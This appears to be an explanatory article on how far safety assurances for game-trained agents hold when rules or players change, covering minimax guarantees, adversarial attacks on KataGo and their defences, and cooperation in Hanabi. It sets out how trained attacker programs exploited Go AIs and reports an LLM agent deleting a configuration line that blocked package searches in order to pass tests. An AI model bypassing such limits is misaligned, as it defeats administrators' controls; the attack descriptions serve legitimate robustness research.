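# Which safety assurances of game-trained agents survive when rules and players change

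## What is assured in a closed game, and what an open setting changes

A game-trained agent is a program that learned its behaviour by acting repeatedly in an environment that scores the outcome. The environment may be poker, a driving simulator or a set of programming tasks with an automatic marker. Before releasing such an agent, people usually want an assurance, which is a claim, backed by proof or tests, that the agent has some stated property. Most assurances come from closed settings, where the rules are fixed, the possible players are known, and each round ends before a new one starts afresh. Roads, markets and company computer networks are open settings, where the rules change, unknown players arrive, and there is no reset. Game theory, machine learning and safety engineering can each help determine which assurances still hold in open settings.

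A small case shows the trouble. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, gave language-model agents jobs to do on a computer's command line. One job was to read a folder of log files, count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO, and write down the three counts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 93.2% of its attempts on the set of 118 jobs that this one came from. Then the researchers stored the same logs in a different text encoding, which puts an extra zero byte between the letters. The filenames, the instructions and the marking script stayed the same. In one run GPT-5.5 searched for the words, got zeros, found the zeros suspicious, searched again in the same way, and reported that the logs contained none of the three. The right counts were 4, 3 and 8. (A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, got them in one of its runs by looking at the raw bytes.)

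With one such change to each job, GPT-5.5's pass rate over the set fell to 71.7%. This drop doesn't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose changes that would break the standard solution. They also kept only altered jobs that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once, so the model was able to do them, but its 93% pass rate on the original jobs was not enough to conclude that it could reliably do a task such as counting log lines.

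### The vocabulary of games

An agent is anything that observes and acts. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action from what it observes. The environment returns a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. An episode is one round of interaction, from a starting position to an end.

The standard model of a game for one agent is the Markov decision process. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which one state follows another under each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, up to a last step T. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on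 the present state and action, not on how play got there. The model also assumes that the probabilities and the rewards stay constant over time.

A Markov game extends this to several agents. Each agent has its own reward, and the next state depends on what all of them do. In self-play, an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself. Designers often hope self-play will reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

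Counting log lines fits the form of a one-player game with a short episode. Singh and colleagues write each job as an instruction, an environment and a grader that returns pass or fail. The contents of the machine are the state, the typed commands are the actions and the grade is the reward. Developers also train models on such games. When the same researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 graded jobs, its pass rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on ordinary test jobs, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered versions. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses actual games, with 20 text games in which a language-model agent gets a goal, a set of actions and a final score at the end of each episode.

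People offer a language model's pass rate on graded tasks as an assurance about the model. That pass rate is a game result and depends on a game's assumptions, even though the model learned most of what it knows from text before it was graded.

### An assurance has four blanks

A complete assurance has the form *the agent has property X, under rules G, with players P, for time T, except with probability ε*.

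Safety engineers already use a similar idea. Electropedia's *safety integrity* (2017), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines the term as a system's ability to achieve its safety functions under stated conditions, in a stated environment, for a stated duration. Johnson, in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, reproduces a related definition that expresses this ability as a probability. Neither definition lists players separately. For a pressure valve, which has no opponent, "environment" can cover everything outside the machine. For game-trained agents, it is useful to split the environment into rules and players, since either can change while the other stays fixed.

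The most fully specified assurance comes from poker. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) computed a strategy called Cepheus by repeated self-play. On average, Cepheus falls short of the value of the game by at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand. This assurance applies to Texas hold'em with two players and fixed bet sizes, and it holds against any opponent, including one who knows the entire strategy.

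For the length of play, the researchers imagined that opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, so the standard deviation of the average over 61 million hands is 5/√61,000,000, or about 0.00064. Multiplying this by 1.64, the one-sided 95% point of the bell curve, gives roughly a thousandth of a big blind per hand. A strategy that gives away less than this cannot be distinguished from a perfect one with 95% confidence within a human lifetime.

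Claims about deployed systems aim for the same form with less evidence. They are usually made in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI coding agent to write its product code. The top claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months stays below 1 in 10,000, even if the agent is updated. The example is meant to try out a method, and the paper does not argue that any current agent meets the claim.

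In a closed game, the game's definition fills in these entries. The scoring rule gives the property, the assumption of constant probabilities and rewards gives the rules, the list of agents in the Markov game gives the players, and the end of the episode gives the time. Because every episode starts afresh under the same conditions, a tester can also run thousands of them and measure ε as a frequency. All of this is stipulated rather than learned from the setting where the agent will work. In the log-counting case, the rules entry included an assumption no one had written down, that text files use the usual encoding.

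Older safety practice depends on similar stability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes among the requirements of traditional safety cases. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds a human-managed change process to these requirements, which is hard to maintain once AI tools produce both the changes and the evidence about them.

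### Three changes, and noise

An open setting can change the rules of a game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made many small changes to Atari games, most of which made the games easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road full of moving cars, and one altered version makes the cars stand still. Every type of agent they tested did markedly worse on the altered games overall.

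But some rule changes don't matter. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect and a defector gains at a cooperator's expense. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 did not change the results. When another change gave the cooperator the larger payoff whenever one player cooperated and the other defected, the more cooperative strategies did better than the others.

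New players can change a result even when the rules stay the same. In the poker half of the same study, one rule-based agent finished with between 46% and 56% of the money against most opponents, but with 24% against an opponent that chose its actions at random. A tester who left out the random player would have missed this weakness. Players who learn are harder still to handle, because an agent's best policy then changes as theirs do. Wong and colleagues call this the moving-target problem, and an environment that shifts in this way is nonstationary. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, likewise treats unfamiliar environments and unfamiliar co-players as separate tests of an agent.

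An open setting may also have no last step T at which anyone can add up the score, whereas a poker tournament eventually ends. Kejriwal and colleagues point out that in some games the score resets after each round, while in a poker tournament the cash carries over. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on each bet, with a 60% chance of winning. If someone replaces the money before every bet, the gambler wins six bets in ten on average and looks skilled. If the money carries over, the chance of having any left after ten bets is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

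Random noise differs from a change in rules or players because the rules of the game fix its odds. In the Atari experiments, the agents trained under a setting that repeated the previous action with probability 0.25, whatever the agent had just chosen. In poker the deck is shuffled, and Kejriwal and colleagues played 1,000 hands per pairing to average out the luck of the cards. A rough way to tell noise from change is to ask whether more episodes of the old game would eventually have exposed the problem. They would if the problem came from noise, but no number of hands against a familiar opponent will show how an agent performs against an unfamiliar one.

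Openness in this sense is different from open-endedness. An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn to predict. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a television showing static as an example of something that is not open-ended, because static offers nothing new once a viewer has learned what it is like. The paper counts AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, as open-ended because in training the program kept finding play that surprised experts and that they could learn from, all within the rules of Go. A system can therefore be open-ended in a closed setting, and a single rule change is enough to make a setting open without making it open-ended.

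### Proof and testing, safety and skill

Some assurances rest on a proof and others on a test record, and the two can support different conclusions about the same agent. The poker result rests on a proof. It bounds what the best possible opponent could win over the whole game, so it covers every opponent, including those that have never existed. Match results can miss weaknesses that such a calculation finds, as earlier poker programs show. In matches against Cepheus, the 2009 version of the program Hyperborean looked slightly better than the 2008 version, losing 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand rather than 22.5, though the margins of error overlapped. But the best possible opponent could have won 440.8 thousandths per hand from the 2009 version, up from 266.8 for the 2008 version.

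Tests in the game an agent trained on can also miss its reliance on cues that may not hold in other settings. Blüml and colleagues describe agents trained on the Atari game Pong that learned to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball. This works well in ordinary Pong, so scores from ordinary Pong don't reveal it. A proof gives stronger assurance than a test under the conditions it assumes, but none outside them. The Cepheus bound, for example, no longer applies once a third player joins the game.

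The property blank also needs care, because skill and safety are different properties. Skill means getting a high score. Safety means that the agent avoids some harm, keeps within some limit, or goes on cooperating with those around it. In one run from Singh and colleagues, the model GPT-OSS-120B had to repair Python's package installer. The researchers had planted a line in a configuration file that stopped the installer from searching for packages, and the model found the line, deleted it and passed both tests. The researchers wanted to see this skill. But on a real machine, an administrator might have put the line there on purpose to keep outside code off, and deleting it would then break a limit. The grader would give full marks in both cases. The researchers say that their evaluation measures adaptation to a task and does not establish that an agent's behaviour is safe.

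People use skill as evidence of safety, sometimes reasonably. When failing at the task causes the harm, as when a car misjudges a gap in traffic, a high score is direct evidence of safety. A low score can also be evidence of safety, because a model that cannot carry out a cyberattack cannot do harm that way. Specialists call this an inability argument.

Either use of a score needs an argument connecting it to the safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights succeeded. For a game-trained agent, the missing reasoning would have to show that the score counts the harm in question and that the conditions behind the score match those where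 the agent will be used. An inability argument must also show that the agent will stay incapable. Training that strengthens a claim based on high skill can therefore undo one based on low skill.

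## Protection against opponents the agent has never met

The bound on Cepheus's losses can hold against every opponent because two-player poker is zero-sum: whatever one player wins, the other loses. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that in any such game with finitely many options, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest average payoff to which the other can limit them. A game with two options for each player shows how this works.

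### A floor that holds against anyone

Two players, Row and Column, each choose one of two options without seeing the other's choice. The table gives Row's winnings, which equal Column's losses.

| | Column's first option | Column's second option |
|---|---|---|
| Row's first option | 2 | −1 |
| Row's second option | −1 | 1 |

If Row always plays the first row, an opponent who notices will always play the second column, and Row will lose 1 every round. Suppose instead that Row chooses at random, playing the first row 40% of the time. Row then averages 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2 against the first column and 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 against the second. Row therefore also averages 0.2 against an opponent who mixes the two columns.

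This 0.2 is the strategy's minimax floor, the average payoff it guarantees against any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game. No strategy for Row has a higher floor, because Column can hold Row to 0.2 by playing the first column 40% of the time. The highest possible floor is called the value of the game. A strategy's exploitability is how far below that value a best-responding opponent can push its average payoff. It is zero for Row's 40% strategy and 1.2 for always playing the first row, which has a floor of −1.

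Row doesn't need to know anything about the opponent. Column may know the 40% figure, study a million earlier rounds, or hand over to another player halfway through, and Row still averages at least 0.2 a round, even if the game never ends. But Row must keep each random draw secret until both players have chosen, since an opponent who could predict the draws would win 1 every round. The 0.2 minimum is an average, so Row will still lose many individual rounds.

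The 40% strategy protects Row, but it can also win less than another strategy would against a predictable opponent. Against somebody who always plays the first column, Row could win 2 a round by always playing the first row, while the 40% strategy still earns 0.2.

### The same strategy after the payoffs change

If the 2 in the table changes to a 0 and Row keeps the old strategy, Row still averages 0.2 against the second column but now averages 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 against the first. Row's guaranteed average therefore drops from 0.2 to −0.6. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the new game's value to Row is only −1/3, which Row can guarantee by playing the first row two-thirds of the time. The remaining loss of about 0.27 is exploitability, which the old strategy did not have in the original game.

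If no payoff in the table changes by more than e, a fixed strategy's floor, its lowest result against any opponent, can't fall by more than e, because each result is a weighted average of the payoffs. In the example, e is 2 and the floor fell by 0.8, because Row plays the altered row only 40% of the time. The value of the game also changes by at most e, so exploitability can grow by at most 2e.

The bound is quite reassuring for poker. If a casino began charging players up to a hundredth of a big blind per hand, Cepheus's floor would fall by no more than a hundredth of a big blind. The bound helps less in games that end only in a win or a loss. In Go, White gets extra points because Black moves first, and giving White one more point would turn some of Black's narrow wins into losses. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, e is 1, and the bound allows Black's floor to fall to zero.

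The bound also assumes that the opponent has the same options as before. If Column gains a third option that gives Row a payoff of −5 in either row, Row's guaranteed minimum becomes −5, even though the original payoffs are unchanged.

### A third player

A stranger who takes Column's seat leaves the floor where it was. A stranger who joins as a third player can remove it.

Suppose three players each pick heads or tails, and the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays. When everyone tosses a fair coin, each player has a 1/4 chance of being the odd one out and losing 2, a 1/2 chance of matching exactly one other player and winning 1, and a 1/4 chance of matching both and winning nothing. Each player's average payoff is therefore 0.

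Two of the players then secretly agree to toss one coin and both pick the side it lands on. The third player can no longer be in a majority of two. Half the time all three match and nobody pays, and half the time the third player is alone and loses 2. That averages −1 whether the third player always picks heads, always picks tails, or mixes the two. The third player could detect the partnership by watching earlier rounds, but still couldn't predict the next toss.

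Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this game to show how different three players are from two. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same game at half the stakes and shows that the hidden coin isn't essential. Any fixed strategy loses if both opponents happen to pick the side that it picks less often. In some symmetric games, opponents who choose independently can hold a player below an equal share even when the player knows the exact probabilities of each opponent's choices.

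Their experiments show what this means for self-play. The two opponents in one game chose the second option 51% of the time, so a player did slightly better by always choosing the second option too. Self-play from scratch, which never looks at the real opponents, settled on the wrong option in 52% of 100 runs. A simple learner that studied the opponents' actual choices found the right option every time. But when Ge and colleagues then let the opponents change their strategy to do as much harm as possible, the learner lost just as heavily as the self-play agents. (How well a player can do by continuing to learn is a separate matter, and depends on how fast the others change.)

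Some games with more than two players allow a weaker form of protection. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) defines a strategy's vulnerability as how much its payoff can fall when new players replace the ones it trained with. The paper proves a limit on vulnerability for games that are close to a set of separate two-player contests, provided that a stable outcome of the whole game is also nearly stable within each contest.

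A small game from the paper shows why the second condition is needed. One player can relax or defend, while two others can attack either each other or the first player. While the two attack each other, the first player does fine by relaxing, and none of the three gains by switching alone. If both then turn on the first player, they both gain and the first player loses. The first player is vulnerable because its training never included a situation where relaxing was dangerous. This can happen even if the players have no shared random signal, such as a coin flip.

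Six-player poker programs have beaten professionals without a guaranteed minimum payoff. MacQueen and Wright's experiments on a miniature form of poker suggest this may be because self-play ends up in a part of the game that behaves much like separate two-player contests. Random seating also helps. Ge and colleagues show that a player at a table of n, with opponents drawn at random from a pool of N people, earns almost the same as against n − 1 copies of the pool's average player. On a payoff scale from −1 to 1, the difference is at most 2(n − 2)²/N, or about 0.003 for six seats and a pool of 10,000. This guarantee applies only when opponents are drawn at random, so it no longer holds if two partners can arrange to sit together.

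### What self-play approximates

Go has two players and one winner, so there is a strategy that guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, but it is hard to find. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). In the classic version, each player keeps finding the best reply to everything the other has done so far. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for any program to find exact best replies across all of them. Real programs instead adjust a neural network using only the games they play against themselves. This usually makes them stronger, but it doesn't prove what result they can guarantee against an opponent they have never met.

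In small enough games, a computer can calculate the best reply to a strategy and so measure its exploitability exactly. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) released exact calculations for five games that are large for this kind of computation, and used them to compare learning methods over more than 7,000 training runs. The specialised methods designed to find equilibria did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

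For larger games, researchers freeze the agent and train an attacker against it. *NashPG* (2025) reports exact exploitability for two miniature poker games and uses a trained attacker instead for larger ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a thesis, estimates exploitability from the attacker's success rate. Agents that had trained in a two-player setting, some of them against a population of opponents, were mostly harder to exploit than one that had trained alone.

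Testing an agent against an attacker can overestimate the agent's worst-case performance but can't underestimate it. A win for the attacker proves that the worst case is at least that bad, while a loss may only mean that the attacker was weak.

### The attack on KataGo

The best-known test of this sort began in 2022, when Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than any human.

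The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights. The attacker started from random play and first faced weak early versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

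The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while those stones still kept KataGo from scoring that territory. KataGo lost 99.9% of these games when it played without search. The attacker had used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

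So the researchers trained another attacker against the repaired version of KataGo. This one builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones, which now form a ring that the attacker can capture. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

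This "cyclic" attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo somewhat, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate.

A perfect Go player who took each colour half the time would win at least half of its games. If the colours in these games were evenly split, KataGo's 97.3% loss rate puts its floor below 3% and its exploitability at 47 percentage points or more. This had not shown up in years of victories over strong opponents. KataGo came out in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did.

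Although the attacker beats KataGo, which beats everybody else, it is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Some researchers had expected skill in games like Go to become more orderly at high levels, so that a player who beats a champion would also beat the people the champion beats.

Two other superhuman programs shared the weakness. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the attack himself. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start.

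### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the trick was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it was soon winning 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tested this defence at greater length, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

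In the first defence, KataGo's developers kept adding hand-made examples of the trick, and the original attacker then won 0% of its games. After retraining with 8% of the computing used for the defence, it won 92% with a slight variation on its old strategy. A separate attacker found a new strategy that got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. In February 2024 the developers added positions from two of the new attackers to the training, and both attackers mostly stopped working. Tseng and colleagues then produced another cyclic attacker that beat the updated program.

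Their second defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo faced the attacker in 18% of its training games and played itself in the rest to maintain its ordinary skill. By the end it could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. However, the last attacker had a headline win rate of 90% with 26% of the computing, falling to 59% at 4,096 visits. The training also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the final version lost 66% of its games against the KataGo network it had started from.

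The third defence was to train a new program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network KataGo used. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings of stones hard to evaluate. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached the level of top human players, but a retrained cyclic attacker beat it 78% of the time.

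The table shows some of Tseng and colleagues' results. The last column compares the total computing used to produce each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the total used to produce the program it attacked.

| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
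| None (2022) | Original cyclic attacker | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
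| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure overstates the transformer's resistance, because most of that computing went into the original attacker. Retraining the attacker for the new target took about 410 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for one day), while training the transformer program took 563.

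KataGo's developer gave a plausible account of the failures in a comment under *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' short summary of this work. Rings of stones are rare when KataGo plays itself, and they vary enormously in size, in what is inside them and in which groups are racing to capture which. Training on some varieties doesn't teach the network to handle the rest. Any one attacker finds one or two of the gaps and has no reason to look for more. The two-stone gift has a different cause. The rule on repeated positions almost never affects the best move, and changing the rule doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions.

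### What "robust" should mean

Tseng and colleagues report that all the defences made attacks harder, and that protecting a Go program against any one fixed attack takes little compute. Wang and colleagues thought it possible that, with far more training against such attacks, attacking KataGo would take more compute than anyone could obtain. Someone who needs a usable program might reasonably settle for that.

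The computing needed to train a successful attacker rose in total but fell slightly as a share of the computing used to train KataGo. The original attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days. The one that beat the May 2024 version took about 3,700 in total and won less often, but KataGo's own training had nearly doubled in the meantime. Only 293 of the later attacker's GPU-days were new, because it started from an earlier attacker. Attackers can build on each other's work, and a person who has learned the trick can use it without any computing. The defender also benefits from sharing, since a published attack is easy to train against, but it must complete that training before the next game.

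Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness, and each leads to a different verdict on these programs.

A program is human-robust if it doesn't make disastrous mistakes that an ordinary competent person would avoid. It fails this standard if an all-knowing observer could hand a few of its decisions to such a person, and the person would consistently and deliberately do much better. All the defended Go programs fail, because an amateur can beat the cyclic attack by capturing the small inner group first.

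Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games while using no more compute per move than the defender. Nobody can measure it directly, because an untried method might need less compute. The compute used to train any attacker that reaches the chosen win rate is an upper limit. For a 50% win rate, the compute used to train the defender is also an upper limit, because repeating that training produces an equal opponent.

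Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's results against an attacker improve as the program gets more computation. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself. The defended programs do fairly well by this measure against some attackers. The new attacker that beat the arms-race version in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Extra computation helped much less against the strongest attackers.

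Calling an agent "robust" therefore tells readers little about which *players P* an assurance covers. A minimax floor covers every opponent. The Go experiments support a narrower assurance, roughly one that covers opponents who have neither spent more than a certain number of GPU-days on an attack nor learned one from somebody else. Of the three definitions, human robustness is closest to what people usually expect when they hear that a program is superhuman.

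Tseng and colleagues think a fully robust Go program may still be possible. Finding attacks was the slow part of their arms race, taking 18 times as much computing as defending, so a faster way to find attacks would let a defender train against many more of them. Samvelyan describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for situations where an agent errs and does not need to train an attacker. Another proposal is to train against a wider range of opponents from the start.

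### Strong agents since 2024

More recent game programs have faced better tests than KataGo did before 2022. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe Ataraxos, a program they built for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. They tested it over 20 games and three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever. They told him the program would not adapt to him, so that he could look for a weakness and keep using it, and paid him $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen.

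This is good evidence that the program has no weaknesses an expert can find in 20 games. But experts had years to study KataGo, and the cyclic trick was found only by a computer search that ran for hundreds of millions of training steps. Sokota and colleagues also found that cutting back too quickly on the part of training that keeps play varied gave fast early gains in strength but often left the program easy to exploit.

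*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a single fixed agent that trained only against its current self and then played on the public ladder of an online war game for two months. It came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%) against people and programs it had never met. Over a slightly longer period, it beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67.

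Those results cover only opponents from the ladder, not anyone who trained a program specifically to beat this agent, which is how KataGo's weakness was found. Training such a program may not be very expensive, because Straka and colleagues have published their training code and needed only four GPUs for a week. An attacker could build a similar agent and practise against it.

Transformers, the network design used in the third defence, are now in regular use in Go. The KataGo project released its first official version with transformer support on 29 July 2026 and added transformers to its main training run in August. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than earlier models, but greater strength alone is no reason to expect the cyclic trick to fail against them, since it worked against the 2024 transformer.

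Ke Jie, a top player who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, thinks the best programs still have this weakness. He said in a live stream that a person can now beat them by pretending to be hopeless at Go and playing chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026). He gave no game records, so it is unclear which programs, or which versions of them, would still lose.

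## Cooperation with partners the agent has never met

A minimax strategy guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. Cooperation can't come with that kind of guarantee, because how well one player's choice works depends on what the partner does. Driving on the left is safe where everyone else does it, but a driver who keeps the same policy in a country that drives on the right becomes a danger. An assurance that an agent cooperates is therefore a claim about a group of policies, and replacing one member can make it false even when the new member, unlike the attackers in Go, means well.

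In a simple coordination game, two players each pick one of ten levers without talking. If they pick the same lever, they score points: nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If they pick different levers, they get nothing. Two programs that train together will settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 every time. Another pair, trained separately, will do the same but probably with a different lever. If the pairs swap partners, they will match about one time in nine and average 0.11. Choosing the 0.9 lever looks like a mistake in training, but it is the only lever that strangers can single out from the rules alone.

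Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used this game to explain two scores. The self-play score is the average result when both players come from the same training run. The cross-play score is the average result when they come from different runs of the same training method. A self-play score far above the cross-play score means that the agents rely on habits they formed together. Zero-shot coordination is the harder goal of playing well with a new partner with no joint practice.

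### Private conventions in Hanabi

Most of the research on this problem uses Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The team has to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and three wrong plays end the game. A player can spend one of eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand.

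Eight tokens are too few to describe every card, so good players give hints extra meaning. If two players agree to name a colour only when the card is safe to play, "green" also means "play it". Two copies of a program in self-play can settle on any such code, since training rewards whatever works between them.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect on twelve agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong self-play method from 2019. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with each other. One agent named a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a partner from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

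The remedy, Other-Play, shows each learner a randomly recoloured copy of the game, so that one player's red may be the other's blue. A code that depends on a particular colour then stops working during training. Formally, the method maximises the average score between a policy and relabelled versions of itself, over all the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Other-Play alone raised the cross-play score to 15.32. An extra training task, predicting whether each card was playable, raised it slightly more by itself, to 17.65. Combining the two raised it to 22.07.

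Other-Play also comes with a proof that if designers have no way to agree on labels and one of them uses Other-Play, the other can't do better than to use it too. The *players P* in this assurance are partners whose designers made the same choice, so it doesn't cover human players. When 20 members of a board-game club played one game with each of two bots, they averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. That self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with similar agents was a poor guide to how it would play with people.

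Some of the same researchers went further a year later. In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, while expecting sensible moves from now on. A hint of "green" then means only that the card is green, because a random player's choice of hint gives nothing else away. The next level of training assumes that past moves came from a first-level player, and so on up, which lets conventions back in one step at a time. In theory each level has exactly one solution, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy. (The proof covers games of limited length in which players take turns.)

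The 2021 paper tested several methods in two-player Hanabi, including with a bot that had learned to imitate people from records of online games.

| Training method | With its training partner | With agents from other runs | With the bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
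| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The first row somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because those agents also differed in network design. The agent in the last row does much better, with almost no gap between its self-play and cross-play scores. But it still lost about seven points when its partner was produced by a different method and played in a human style.

Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, described the game to their agent, R3D2, in words and had it judge each possible action from its wording. R3D2 learned through ordinary self-play, without special training against private codes, yet its two-player cross-play score was about the same as its self-play score. The researchers think this is because two positions that differ only in colour read almost identically as text. A version with text descriptions but the usual fixed list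 of actions did worse in cross-play, so describing the game in text explains only part of the gain.

R3D2 can also play in games of two to five players, and agents trained with different numbers of players can play together. In most cases, it cooperated better with agents from several other training methods than those agents did with each other. All of these partners were programs, so the result doesn't show how well R3D2 would play with people.

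### The Concordia contest

Hanabi players share a single goal, but agents that belong to different owners usually have some interests in common and some in conflict. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest about such situations. Concordia is a simulator in which agents say in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens.

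The contest had five kinds of scenario. Friends had to choose a pub when each had a favourite and some pubs closed unexpectedly. Fruit merchants haggled over prices, and workers decided whether to give up wages to join a strike. Village elders negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

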